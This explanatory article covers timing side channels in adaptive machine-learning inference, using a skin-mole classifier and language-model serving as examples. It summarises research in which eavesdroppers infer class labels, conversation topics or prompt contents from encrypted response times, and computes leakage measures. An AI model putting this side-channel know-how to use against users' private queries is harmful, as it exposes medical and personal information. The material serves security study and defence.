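# What timing reveals about inputs to adaptive machine-learning models

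## Adaptive inference and why its running time depends on the input

Adaptive inference runs a machine-learning model so that the amount of computation depends on the input or on results the system has already stored. Providers use it because large models are slow and expensive to run, and many inputs do not need the whole model. As a side effect, response time depends on what the user asked, so someone who measures it may learn something about the input even when encryption hides both the question and the answer. When an observable response time depends on something meant to stay secret, computer scientists call that dependence a timing channel.

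*Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024) demonstrates the problem with an invented firm, Fictitious Health Company. A health worker uploads a photograph of a skin mole to the firm's website, and a neural network on the firm's server classifies the mole as benign or malignant. One of the networks tested, Branchy-AlexNet, has three exits. It answers at the first exit, after its early layers, if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it continues to the second exit and, if necessary, to the third. Each later exit takes more computation. The early layers recognise benign moles more easily than malignant ones, so a mole that gets a fast reply is more likely to be benign.

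The eavesdropper in this example shares a network with the health worker. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, encrypts the photograph and the verdict but does not hide when packets leave and arrive. Ordinary capture software such as Wireshark records both times, and the gap between them is the travel time plus the server's running time. The eavesdropper is also a customer of the firm, and has already sent in mole pictures with known diagnoses and noted how long each one took. According to the IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), the current specification of TLS 1.3, an observer can exploit both the length and the timing of encrypted packets. The protocol has no specific defence against this, though it lets applications pad their messages. Applications have to prevent any leaks they create themselves.

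### From input to answer

Inference means running a trained model on a new input. A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. An ordinary image classifier runs every layer once for every picture, so a picture of a malignant mole takes as much arithmetic as a picture of a benign one.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts one token and adds it to the text before predicting the next. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) explains that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can verify a run of proposed tokens much faster than it could generate them one by one.

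Providers usually host both kinds of model on their own machines, and users reach them over the internet. Many customers share one model, so an attacker can practise on the same model that the victim uses. The largest providers of language models also stream their replies, sending text as it becomes ready. An eavesdropper can therefore measure a series of times for each query to a language model, but only one for each query to a classifier. Carlini and Nasr point out that classical timing attacks measure differences of microseconds, such as those that reveal whether a memory address is in a processor's cache, whereas a language model often needs a fraction of a second to generate a single token.

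### Ways of doing less work

An early exit is a small classifier attached partway through a network. It produces a provisional answer, with a probability for each class, and the system compares a measure of certainty with a fixed threshold to decide whether to stop there. Branchy-AlexNet uses entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the two kinds of mole give an entropy of about 0.06, while 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.1, the first picture exits and the second continues through the network, so the running time depends on where each picture exits. BranchyNet applied the idea to image networks in 2016. According to the short history in *LayerRoute* (2026), DeeBERT applied it to text in 2020, and CALM let tokens in a reply exit at different depths in 2022.

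*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines a cascade as a system that tries a small, fast model first and turns to a larger one only if it judges the first response insufficient. Every query takes the time needed for the small model's attempt and the check, and a hard query also takes the time of the larger model's run. A router picks one model before any of them answers, so the time depends on which model it picks. The paper also describes systems that estimate how hard a question is and then decide whether the model should write out its reasoning before it answers. Writing out the reasoning can make the wait much longer, since it may run to thousands of tokens.

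Layer skipping leaves out parts of the middle of a network. In SkipNet, a small gating network uses the output of one layer to determine whether to run the next block of layers. In BlockDrop, a separate policy network uses the image to select all the blocks to run in advance. An input's execution path is the part of the computation that the system performs for it. Branchy-AlexNet has three paths, one for each exit, whereas Akinsanya and Brennan counted 469 in a BlockDrop network of 54 blocks. Many of those 469 paths must take nearly the same time, because they run the same number of similar blocks. An observer can therefore tell how much the network skipped more easily than which blocks it skipped.

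Language models can make this choice separately for each token, but less computation does not always mean less time. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) tested FlexiDepth, which skips on average 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, and found that it generated text 14.6 to 21 per cent more slowly than the unmodified model. With one request at a time, the time spent deciding what to skip cancelled the time saved. With eight requests in a batch, the hardware still had to run every layer that any of them needed. Da and colleagues then wrote serving software that groups tokens by their skipping decisions. Near the server's capacity, it cut the mean response time on a set of mathematics problems by 36.8 per cent compared with standard software. So a model whose computation depends on the input may have a weak timing channel or none, and better engineering could create one. Even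 then, the tokens in a batch are processed together, so one user's delay partly depends on other users' tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models have several parallel sub-networks, called experts, in a layer, and a gate sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Every token gets the same amount of arithmetic, but running time still varies because the experts run on different processors. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (Shahout, Cai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a step ends only when the most heavily loaded route has finished. Suppose a batch of 40 tokens makes 80 assignments to eight experts, each on its own processor. An even spread gives every expert ten. If one expert gets twenty, its processor has twice the average load, and the batch cannot finish until that processor does. Shahout and colleagues found that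 latency rises almost linearly with this ratio of the highest load to the average.

Speculative decoding and prefix caches speed up language models without skipping any layers. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them in one pass, so the reply comes faster where the draft model guesses well. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that on vLLM, a widely used serving engine, the share of proposed tokens that the target model accepts varies between positions in the text, between requests and between datasets. A prefix cache stores intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. This shortens the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the reply.

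### What counts as a timing channel

Akinsanya and Brennan say a timing channel exists if the set of all possible inputs contains two non-empty, disjoint subsets that an observer can tell apart by the response time. Carlini and Nasr describe the attacker's task as a guessing game. A user flips a coin to decide whether to send a message that has some property or one that lacks it. The attacker sees only when the pieces of the exchange arrive, and succeeds by guessing correctly more than half the time whether the message has the property. The property can be as broad as "this is about medical advice" or as narrow as "this contains the number 527".

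Both versions concern the time the observer sees, which can differ from the work the machine does. If two exits are half a millisecond apart, an observer whose connection adds little random delay may distinguish them at once, but one whose connection adds several milliseconds will see their times overlap. A provider can also deliberately break the link between response time and work. *Mirage* (2026), a proposed defence for shared prefix caches, still reuses stored results but delays the reply until its timing looks like that of a reply computed from scratch.

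The definition is broad enough to include many harmless timing channels. Suppose that half of the pictures leaving at each of the three exits show malignant moles. An observer who worked out which exit a picture took would learn nothing new about the mole. Akinsanya and Brennan therefore add the notion of an attribute, a property that has exactly one value from a finite list for each input. The class label is an attribute, and so is whether an image exceeds a certain resolution. A sensitive attribute is one that the attacker wants to learn, and the channel becomes a privacy problem when the sets of inputs that timing separates contain different proportions of its values.

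Cryptographers often apply a much stricter standard, under which the secret must not affect the running time at all. *Violet* (2026), a logical framework for proving programs secure, expresses this by adding a tick to a log for every expensive operation. A program is constant-time exactly if the secret input does not affect the number of ticks. Code that performs one such operation for every 1 in a secret 64-bit number fails, because a number with forty 1s produces four times as many ticks as a number with ten. An early-exit network also fails, because it is designed to perform fewer operations on some inputs than on others. Even if a program passes, memory access and caching can still make its clock time vary.

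### Three causes of variation

In early exits, cascades and most layer skipping, the amount of computation depends on how difficult the input is. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the input, so a mole that puzzles a dermatologist may be easy for the network's early layers. In Carlini and Nasr's example, the token after "1 + 2 =" is easier to predict than the token after "log(53.5) =", so a model that adapts its computation to each token will use less for the sum.

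Running time also depends on the output's length and predictability. Length matters even for a language model with no adaptive features, because 400 tokens take roughly twice as long to write as 200. Predictability matters under speculative decoding, which produces a stock phrase in a burst but slows down at an unusual name. To separate the two effects, Carlini and Nasr asked for just 150 tokens of output when comparing prompts, so that a longer answer could not reveal which prompt was used. Because the output depends on the input, its timing can reveal information about the input even when the output itself is not the secret.

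Unlike difficulty and output, state left by earlier requests can make the same prompt take a different time when it is sent again. To exploit timing differences caused by difficulty or output, an attacker has to watch the victim's own traffic. If users share a cache, the attacker can instead send their own requests and learn from the delay whether someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates attacks on inference timing, which exploit how predictable a text is, from attacks on cache timing.

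Some systems combine these causes. For example, a service that switches on written reasoning for hard questions generates more text for them, so difficulty affects running time through output length. Mixture-of-experts routing doesn't fit neatly under any of the three causes, because the delay depends on which tokens share a batch.

### What a timing channel is not

Traffic that leaks information through timing often leaks it through packet size too. If a service sends each token in its own packet, the packet's size reveals roughly how many letters the token has, and an attacker can try to reconstruct text from a sequence of these lengths. Speculative decoding leaks through both timing and packet size. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tracked correct and incorrect guesses by the number of tokens in each round or by packet size, whereas a purely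 timing-based attack uses the pauses between packets. Padding every packet to the same size removes the size signal but leaves the pauses unchanged. Carlini and Nasr note that their timing attack still works after services have patched the token-length leak.

Latency attacks exploit the same variable running time to slow a model down. The attacker crafts an input that makes the model do as much computation as possible, for example to delay a vehicle's controller or exhaust a server. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, class these as attacks on availability and timing channels as a threat to confidentiality. The same component can be vulnerable to both. Object detectors usually end with non-maximum suppression, a step that discards overlapping boxes around the same object and takes longer when there are more boxes. An attack called Groundswell raised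 the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the total delay from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. An observer who only times that step learns something about what the detector found. A cap on the number of boxes would limit the slowdown, but the observer could still measure the variation below the cap.

People often list uniform speed-ups beside adaptive methods, which causes confusion. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and FlashAttention arranges memory access to suit the hardware. Carlini and Nasr classify all three as independent of the data and not vulnerable, because they speed up every input in the same way. A model that uses them can still have a running time that depends on the input, since a quantized network may also have early exits and a distilled language model still takes longer to produce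 a longer answer.

### Sorting the attacks

Attacks on adaptive inference differ in what makes the running time vary, what the attacker learns and what the attacker can do. The attacker may learn a class label, a topic, a language, the text of a prompt, or membership, meaning whether a given record was in the model's training data. A passive attacker only measures a victim's traffic. An active attacker can send probing requests, add text to the victim's prompt or alter the model. The same cause of timing variation can have different consequences depending on what the attacker can do. In Carlini and Nasr's work on efficient language models, passive attackers could learn the topic of a conversation, while an attacker who controlled part of the prompt could recover a phone number from it.

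## How much a running time can reveal

An observer has to make two inferences to get from a running time to a diagnosis. The observer first infers the execution path from the time, concluding from a quick reply that the picture left at the first exit. The observer then infers the sensitive attribute from the path. Most pictures that leave at the first exit show benign moles, so this one probably does too. Either inference can fail even when the other is sound.

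The first fails when different paths take the same time. The observer sees time clusters, which are groups of similar running times that usually share a path. When Akinsanya and Brennan timed the BlockDrop network with 469 paths on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found only two time clusters, so an observer who knew the cluster could not tell which path the network had taken. Random delay on the connection also obscures the path.

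The second inference fails when every path has the same mix of attribute values, and some real networks come close to this. Branchy-AlexNet's running times on CIFAR10 fell into three clusters, but guesses about the class were right only 16 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for blind guessing. RANet processes an image at low resolution first and moves to higher resolutions if its confidence is low. Its running times on CIFAR100 also fell into three clusters, and guesses about which of 20 broad categories an image belonged to were right 7 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for blind guessing.

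### Measuring the leak

The observer's best guess in each time cluster is the attribute value that is most common there. Write P(c) for the share of inputs in cluster c, and P(a|c) for the share of that cluster's inputs that have the value a. Then

best accuracy = Σ_c P(c) · max_a P(a|c)

This formula comes from quantitative information flow, the study of how much a system reveals about its secrets. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, call the quantity posterior Bayes vulnerability. In Akinsanya and Brennan's results for RANet on skin moles, for example, the three clusters held 23.35, 21.55 and 55.09 per cent of the images, and guesses in them were right 95.05, 62.07 and 66.39 per cent of the time. Multiplying each cluster's share by its accuracy and adding the results gives about 72 per cent.

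That figure means little without a baseline. *F-BLEAU* (2019), a method for estimating leaks from samples, compares the best possible attacker with one who sees no output and so always guesses the most common value. Half of the moles in the RANet test were malignant, so the baseline was 50 per cent.

The formula also limits how accurate an observer can be using only the cluster. If an attribute has k equally common values, each value accounts for 1/k of all inputs, so no cluster can add more than 1/k to the accuracy. Three clusters can therefore give at most 30 per cent accuracy on ten classes and 15 per cent on 20 categories, while two clusters could separate two diagnoses perfectly. This limit probably helps explain why, as Akinsanya and Brennan noticed, early-exit networks and cascades leaked less when the attribute had more possible values. BlockDrop's two clusters should allow at most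 20 per cent on CIFAR10, but the attack reached 26 per cent. It used the times themselves, so it must have picked up differences within a cluster.

The other common measure counts bits. The uncertainty about an attribute, H(A), is the same entropy that Branchy-AlexNet computes at its exits, but with logarithms to base 2, so a diagnosis that is equally likely to be benign or malignant carries 1 bit. The leak is the mutual information between the attribute and the time, meaning the average amount by which seeing the time reduces that uncertainty:

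I(A;T) = H(A) − H(A|T)

For RANet, suppose that each cluster's accuracy equals the share of its more common diagnosis. The fast cluster then leaves 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, and the other two leave 0.96 and 0.92. The weighted average is 0.78, so the running time leaks 0.22 bits about the diagnosis. Learning which cluster a picture belongs to gives the observer 1.44 bits in total, so most of what the observer learns from the time is unrelated to the diagnosis.

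Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and colleagues (2019) applied the same measure to ordinary software in *Efficient Detection and Quantification of Timing Leaks with Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to predict a program's running time, then used it to count how many secrets share each distinguishable timing behaviour. For a Java application called SnapBuddy, they found a leak of 3.0 bits, which is as much as an observer would learn if timing sorted equally likely secrets into eight equal groups.

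An attacker's guessing accuracy and the average number of bits leaked can rank two leaks in opposite orders. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, compares two programs that handle a random secret number. The first program prints the whole number if its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last three bits. For a 16-bit number, the first leaks about 2.2 bits on average and the second leaks 3, so the second is worse by this measure. But an attacker can guess the entire secret correctly at least one time in eight with the first program, and only one time in 8,192 with the second.

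### Why timing cannot beat the path

Suppose that running time depends on the input only through the execution path. An observer who knew the path could then imitate the timing by drawing a random time from the distribution of times for that path. The imitation would have the same statistical relationship to the diagnosis as the real time. This observer therefore learns nothing more about the diagnosis from the real time, and someone who sees only the time can predict the diagnosis no better than someone who sees the path. In symbols, if P(t|path, a) = P(t|path), then I(A;T) ≤ I(A;path), and the same ordering holds for the best achievable accuracy.

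This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) gives a security version of it, in which processing a system's output further cannot make the system less secure. If the mix of diagnoses in a provider's own logs is the same at every exit, timing will not help an eavesdropper infer a diagnosis, however precisely they measure it.

The inequality holds on average, so individual cases can go the other way. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) gives an example in which one random step in a system flips the true answer and a second flips it back. An attacker who saw the intermediate answer would guess wrong, while one who saw only the final answer would guess right.

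The condition about the path can also fail. A larger photograph takes longer to upload, whichever exit it later takes. A language model may run the same layers for every token, but a longer reply still takes longer to produce. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses the link between time and reply length to infer properties of the input. With the model Gemma2-9b-IT, the attack's success rate changed by only 3.5 per cent on average when it used measured times instead of the true number of output tokens. For the inequality to hold for such a model, the path has to include the number of tokens and any state left by earlier requests, such as a filled cache.

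### What an average hides

Best accuracy and mutual information both average over all inputs, so a severe leak that affects few users can look the same as a mild one that affects everyone. On CIFAR10, guesses of an image's class from BlockDrop's running time were right 26 per cent of the time overall, but 98.94 per cent of the time in one of the two clusters, which held 4.8 per cent of the images.

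Alvim and colleagues allow for a more pessimistic measure, which uses the most revealing observation instead of the average. Differential privacy, a strict standard for data releases, similarly limits what any output can reveal, even one that almost never occurs. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argue that this is often too strict for side channels and reduces performance too much. They propose averaging over the observations, but only for the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart. None of these measures suits every purpose, though reporting only the overall average seems hard to justify for a medical service.

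The worst cluster can be misleading because it may be tiny. BlockDrop on CIFAR100 had a cluster with 100 per cent accuracy that held 0.04 per cent of the inputs, or four of the 10,000 test images. RANet with very strict exit thresholds had a perfect cluster with 0.5 per cent of the mole pictures, or 12 out of 2,400. Even if the true rate were only 80 per cent, all twelve guesses would be correct about 7 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker still because Akinsanya and Brennan made the 2,400 pictures by altering copies of 660 originals, so the twelve may come from only a few photographs. Searching many clusters for the purest one will also tend to turn up small clusters that are pure by luck.

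### Base rates

Half of the moles pictured in the RANet test were benign and half were malignant. Real patients' moles are mostly benign, which changes what a reply time reveals. Suppose that 5 per cent of real pictures show malignant moles, and that every guess in RANet's fast cluster was "benign".

In a balanced set of 10,000 pictures, 5,000 are benign and 5,000 malignant. The fast cluster holds 23.35 per cent of them, or 2,335. Of these, 95.05 per cent are benign, which makes 2,219 benign pictures and 116 malignant ones. RANet therefore processes 44.4 per cent of the benign pictures fast and 2.3 per cent of the malignant ones.

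These two rates do not depend on how many pictures of each kind there are, so they also apply to the realistic mix as long as the pictures within each kind resemble those in the test. For 9,500 benign and 500 malignant pictures, the rates give the following numbers.

| | Benign | Malignant | Total | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reply | 4,218 | 12 | 4,230 | 0.3% |
| Slow reply | 5,282 | 488 | 5,770 | 8.5% |
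| All | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |

An eavesdropper who sees a fast reply can lower the estimated chance that a mole is malignant from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. A slow reply raises the estimate only to about 8.5 per cent, so the eavesdropper can rule out cancer with some confidence but cannot diagnose it.

Accuracy also falls on the realistic mix. On the balanced set, guessing "benign" after a fast reply and "malignant" after a slow one is right 71 per cent of the time. On the realistic mix, the same rule is right for 4,218 + 488 pictures, or 47 per cent, while always guessing "benign" is right 95 per cent of the time. "Benign" is the better guess here after either kind of reply, so knowing the timing does not raise the best achievable accuracy. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues make the same criticism of accuracy in membership inference: if one record in ten was in the training data,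 an attack that always answers "non-member" is 90 per cent accurate but reveals nothing about which records were used.

The timing still leaks information, as the change from 5 to 0.3 per cent shows. The leak falls from about 0.2 bits to about 0.03, partly because there is less uncertainty about the diagnosis to remove, only 0.29 bits at a 5 per cent base rate. A slow reply increases the uncertainty to 0.42 bits, because 8.5 per cent is closer to an even chance than 5 per cent. Soares and colleagues discuss this effect. Seeing an output can never raise an attacker's uncertainty on average, but a particular output can raise it, even though the attacker is then better informed about the case at hand.

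Accuracy on a balanced test is therefore best read as evidence that the timing channel exists. To judge the risk to real users, a reader needs the rate of fast replies for each attribute value and a realistic estimate of how common each value is.

The problem is worse when the attribute is rare. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise conversations about money laundering from the packet sizes and timing of encrypted traffic. They projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 of 28 language models, they report that every flagged conversation would be a true hit if the attacker accepted catching only 5 to 20 per cent of the targets. This is a much harder test than a balanced one, and the result is impressive. But the experiment had only 11,716 background questions. Even if none of them caused a false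 alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At 10,000 to one, that would mean two or three false alarms for every target conversation, and the attacker would still miss most of the targets.

### Adding up evidence over several queries

Rakotonirina and Köpf point out in *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks* that one measurement may be enough to reveal a secret with only two possible values. A secret with many possible values, such as a cryptographic key, usually takes many measurements. Whether the information from those measurements accumulates depends on how they are related.

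The simplest case is independent evidence about the same attribute. Observations are independent here if, once the attribute is known, knowing one running time doesn't help predict the next. Their probabilities then multiply, and so do their effects on the odds. A slow reply from RANet is 1.76 times as likely for a malignant mole as for a benign one (97.7 per cent against 55.6). With a 5 per cent base rate, the odds of malignancy start at 1 to 19, and one slow reply multiplies them by 1.76, which gives the 8.5 per cent above. Six independent slow replies would raise the chance to about 61 per cent. A single fast reply would then undo most of this increase, because it divides the odds by about 19.

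Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove a limit on how quickly repeated observations can reduce an attacker's error rate. They divide the best attacker's error rate by the error rate of guessing without any observation, using the pair of secrets for which this ratio is lowest. For two independent observations of the same secret, the combined ratio cannot be lower than the product of the two separate ratios. On a balanced set of moles, one fast-or-slow observation leaves an error rate of 29 per cent instead of 50, a ratio of 0.58. Two observations must therefore leave an error rate of at least 0.58 × 0.58 × 50, or about 17 per cent, and the actual rate is just under 18 per cent.

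At the other extreme, the observer times the same picture six times. Repetition can average out random delay and make it easier to infer the network's path from the timing. But the network takes the same path each time, so once the observer knows the path, further replies add nothing. The chance of malignancy is still 8.5 per cent after six slow replies to one picture, and an observer who multiplied the odds six times would be badly overconfident.

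Rakotonirina and Köpf describe the same contrast for cryptographic programs, using a two-bit secret. If a program's running time depends on how many bits of the secret differ from a number the attacker supplies, supplying 00 sorts the four possible secrets into three groups: 00 alone, 11 alone, and 01 together with 10. Supplying 01 as well separates the last two, so the two queries together reveal the whole secret. If the time instead depends only on how many 1s the secret contains, every query produces the same three groups, so further queries cannot separate 01 from 10.

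An attacker does not always have to choose the queries. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, studied attackers who cannot see the messages a device processes. They found that blinding, the common countermeasure to timing attacks on cryptographic hardware, slows the leak, but enough measurements still reveal the complete information because the key stays the same while the messages change.

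Users of an image classifier usually send a different picture each time, so evidence from timing builds up only about something the queries have in common, such as one patient's mole or the topic of one conversation. Even then, the timings are rarely independent. Six photographs of the same mole share its colour and shape, and perhaps the camera and lighting too, so if the early layers can't classify one of them confidently, they probably can't classify the others confidently either. Six slow replies would then put the chance of malignancy somewhere between 8.5 and 61 per cent. To find out where in that range it lies, the observer would have to time several photographs each of many moles with known diagnoses.

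## What timing reveals about an image sent to a classifier

Akinsanya and Brennan tested six adaptive networks on four image datasets. Four of the networks stop early when they are confident enough: Branchy-AlexNet, RANet, SDNet (which adds exits to a standard network) and MSDNet (which analyses a picture at several scales). The other two, BlockDrop and SkipNet, skip blocks in the middle of the network instead. The datasets were the small photographs of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the skin moles, and FairFace, whose faces they divided into three age groups of equal size (up to 19, 20 to 49, and 50 or more).

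### The attack

As in the mole example, the attacker is a customer who first builds a timing profile from pictures of known classes. They know nothing about the classifier's design. They then train a small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, to predict the class from the time alone. Training usually takes minutes. When the victim sends a picture, the attacker measures the reply time and feeds it to this attack network.

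A separate step uses kernel density estimation to find the time clusters. It draws a small bell curve over every recorded time and adds the curves together, so common times form hills, then splits the range at the valleys. For Branchy-AlexNet on images of skin moles, it found three clusters, one for each exit. If two exits take nearly the same time, their hills merge into one. The number of clusters also depends on the width of the bell curves, which Akinsanya and Brennan left at a default value. The attacker can guess without knowing the clusters, but can use them to judge which guesses to trust.

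In the main experiments, one laptop ran the classifier and another, on the same local network, sent the pictures. A round trip between them typically took 1.35 milliseconds and ranged from 0.54 to 1.85. The researchers timed every picture five times and used the average.

### What the six networks leaked

The table shows selected results, all in per cent. "Best cluster" is the cluster in which the attack network was most accurate, and the last column shows the share of all pictures in that cluster.

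| Network | Pictures | Blind guessing | Attack, all pictures | Attack, best cluster | Share in best cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockDrop | CIFAR10 | 10 | 25.93 | 98.94 | 4.80 |
| SkipNet | CIFAR10 | 10 | 17.56 | 60.98 | 1.66 |
| Branchy-AlexNet | CIFAR10 | 10 | 16.11 | 22.22 | 28.81 |
| SDNet | Face ages | 33.33 | 43.21 | 94.29 | 5.42 |
| RANet | Face ages | 33.33 | 43.98 | 81.44 | 12.83 |
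| Branchy-AlexNet | Skin moles | 50 | 70.37 | 82.61 | 27.33 |
| MSDNet | Skin moles | 50 | 68.06 | 89.32 | 20.83 |
| SDNet | Skin moles | 50 | 63.89 | 66.67 | 2.84 |
| SkipNet | Skin moles | 50 | 54.63 | 77.08 | 10.29 |

BlockDrop's best cluster is serious despite holding only 4.80 per cent of the pictures. Each of the ten classes makes up 10 per cent of the pictures, so if the cluster consists almost entirely of one class, an observer could recognise nearly half of that class almost without error. For pictures outside the cluster, the attack was right only 21.57 per cent of the time. For Branchy-AlexNet on skin moles, the guess is less certain but applies to more than a quarter of the pictures.

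Some combinations leaked very little. On CIFAR100, where the attacker chose among 20 broad categories, the attacker's overall accuracy was between 5.06 and 7.33 per cent for all six networks, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

Akinsanya and Brennan also attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, which are not adaptive. The attack was right 46.5 to 50 per cent of the time on skin moles and 31.6 to 34.6 per cent on face ages, no better than chance. VGG-16's times still fell into two clusters, but even in the better one the attack was right only 56.1 per cent of the time on moles. These controls are good evidence that adaptive computation caused most of the leak, although they cover only moles and faces, not the CIFAR pictures.

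Nearly all the overall accuracies from the local network are exact multiples of 1/432 for moles and 1/648 for faces, so the researchers probably held back 432 mole pictures and 648 face pictures to score the attack. SDNet's 94.29 per cent would then be 33 right guesses out of 35, which is compatible with a true rate from about 81 to 99 per cent. BlockDrop's 98.94 per cent fits 93 right guesses out of 94, which makes it a more reliable figure. BlockDrop's perfect score on CIFAR100 comes from a cluster that held only 0.04 per cent of the pictures, so it may be based on a single guess.

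Besides the class, the researchers tested whether timing could distinguish ordinary pictures from adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them. They expected adversarial inputs to need more blocks and so take longer. With BlockDrop, the timing attack was right 62.71 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for blind guessing, and it was always right in a cluster with 4.17 per cent of the inputs. With SkipNet, it was right 56.51 per cent of the time. The researchers made the changes with one simple method, the fast gradient sign attack, so the result may not carry over to adversarial inputs made in other ways.

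### Why some classes exit early

In all four networks that stop early, the fastest cluster contained more benign moles than malignant ones. Akinsanya and Brennan suggest that the features learned by the early layers are more characteristic of benign moles. In the same four networks, the youngest and oldest groups of faces were easier to classify than the middle one, probably because a face in the middle group can be mistaken for either of the others. But the easy CIFAR10 classes differed between BlockDrop and SkipNet, so an attacker can't assume that a profile built on one network will work on another.

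Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann (2023), in *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks*, trace the leak to using a single exit threshold for every class. In one network that recognises spoken words, average confidence was 0.83 for predictions of "on" and 0.76 for predictions of "off". Because both words had to pass the same threshold, the network exited early for 61.61 per cent of its "on" predictions and only 33.44 per cent of its "off" predictions. Nobody trained the network to treat the words differently, but Kannan and colleagues found unequal exit rates in every task they tried.

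This explanation also implies that the exit is tied directly to the network's prediction and only indirectly to the true diagnosis. If a network confidently mistakes a malignant mole for a benign one, the picture exits early, as a benign one would. RANet classified about 87 per cent of the moles correctly, so its predictions usually matched the true diagnoses, but an eavesdropper may be slightly better at inferring what the health worker was told than whether the patient has cancer.

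### Exit thresholds and depth

A provider can make a network faster by accepting less confident answers at the early exits, or more accurate by requiring more confidence. Akinsanya and Brennan tried strict, balanced and relaxed thresholds, which for RANet's first exit were confidences of 0.999994, 0.9994 and 0.906. The table shows how often the attack was right in the fastest cluster, with the share of pictures in that cluster in brackets.

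| Network and pictures | Strict | Balanced | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branchy-AlexNet, face ages | 100% (0.72%) | 78.26% (4.20%) | 36.84% (45.67%) |
| SDNet, face ages | 90.91% (1.47%) | 94.29% (5.42%) | 56.49% (21.67%) |
| RANet, skin moles | 100% (0.50%) | 95.05% (23.35%) | 65.11% (51.42%) |
| MSDNet, skin moles | 100% (3.67%) | 89.32% (20.83%) | 66.96% (49.33%) |

Under a strict threshold, only the pictures that are easiest for the early layers to classify exit immediately, and these mostly belong to one class. Under a relaxed threshold, up to half of all pictures exit immediately, so the fast cluster contains a more ordinary mix of classes. SDNet doesn't follow this pattern exactly, but its strict cluster is so small that the difference could easily be chance. The perfect scores need the same caution, because if the researchers did hold back 432 pictures of moles, RANet's 100 per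 cent comes from about two guesses and MSDNet's from about 16.

Overall accuracy changed much less than accuracy in the fastest cluster. When the thresholds were relaxed, it fell from 73.38 to 64.35 per cent for MSDNet and from 69.91 to 66.20 per cent for RANet. So the threshold mainly determines whether timing reveals a lot about a few users or a little about many. Relaxing the threshold also makes the classifier less accurate. RANet's own accuracy fell from 87.16 to 84.13 per cent, while its running time on the test fell from 55.8 to 37.9 seconds.

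BlockDrop and SkipNet have no exit thresholds, so Akinsanya and Brennan varied their depth instead. The BlockDrop results above come from a network of 54 blocks. With 15 blocks, overall accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 10.67 per cent, barely above chance. Accuracy in the best cluster reached 87.5 per cent, but that cluster held only 0.27 per cent of the pictures. SkipNet's overall accuracy fell only from 17.56 to 15.83 per cent when the researchers cut it from 54 blocks to 18.

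They suggest that deeper networks leak more because they have more execution paths, 469 in the larger BlockDrop compared with 53 in the smaller one. That may be part of the reason, but both versions produced just two time clusters, so most of the extra paths didn't form separate clusters. A deeper network can also skip more blocks, which would widen the time gap between easy and hard pictures. With only two depths per network, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

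### Inferring predictions from a sensor's traffic

Kannan and colleagues studied a different arrangement, in which a battery-powered sensor runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. If the first layers produce a confident enough prediction, the network exits early with that answer and the sensor sends nothing. Otherwise, the sensor encrypts its intermediate results and sends them to the server. An eavesdropper within radio range can therefore tell from the traffic whether the network exited early. If the sensor takes one reading per second and four seconds pass between one message and the next, the network exited early on the three readings in between.

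One exit decision has only two possible values, so it can't identify one of ten classes by itself. But successive sensor readings often belong to the same class, as when a person walks for several minutes, so Kannan and colleagues let the attacker use ten decisions at a time to guess the network's most frequent prediction. For example, if the spoken words "on" and "off" are equally common, an observer can tell them apart from one decision about 64 per cent of the time. Ten independent decisions about the same word would raise this to about 82 per cent.

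The researchers tested ten tasks, including images, speech and physical activity. They compared the attack's accuracy at the exit rate where it did best with its accuracy against a network that exited at random. When the network used its highest class probability to measure confidence, the attack was on average 1.85 times as accurate as it was against random exits. It was right 23.3 per cent of the time instead of 13.2 on CIFAR10, and 27.4 per cent instead of about 12 on handwritten digits. Accuracy reached 100 per cent in a task that distinguished two kinds of food sample, but that test set had only 198 samples, or about 20 blocks of ten.

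They also ran the whole attack on a real microcontroller transmitting over Bluetooth, with 5 per cent of the packets deliberately dropped to imitate a poor connection. The attacker recovered the exit decisions correctly and guessed the wearer's activity correctly in 52 per cent of 50 blocks, compared with 12 per cent when the exits were random.

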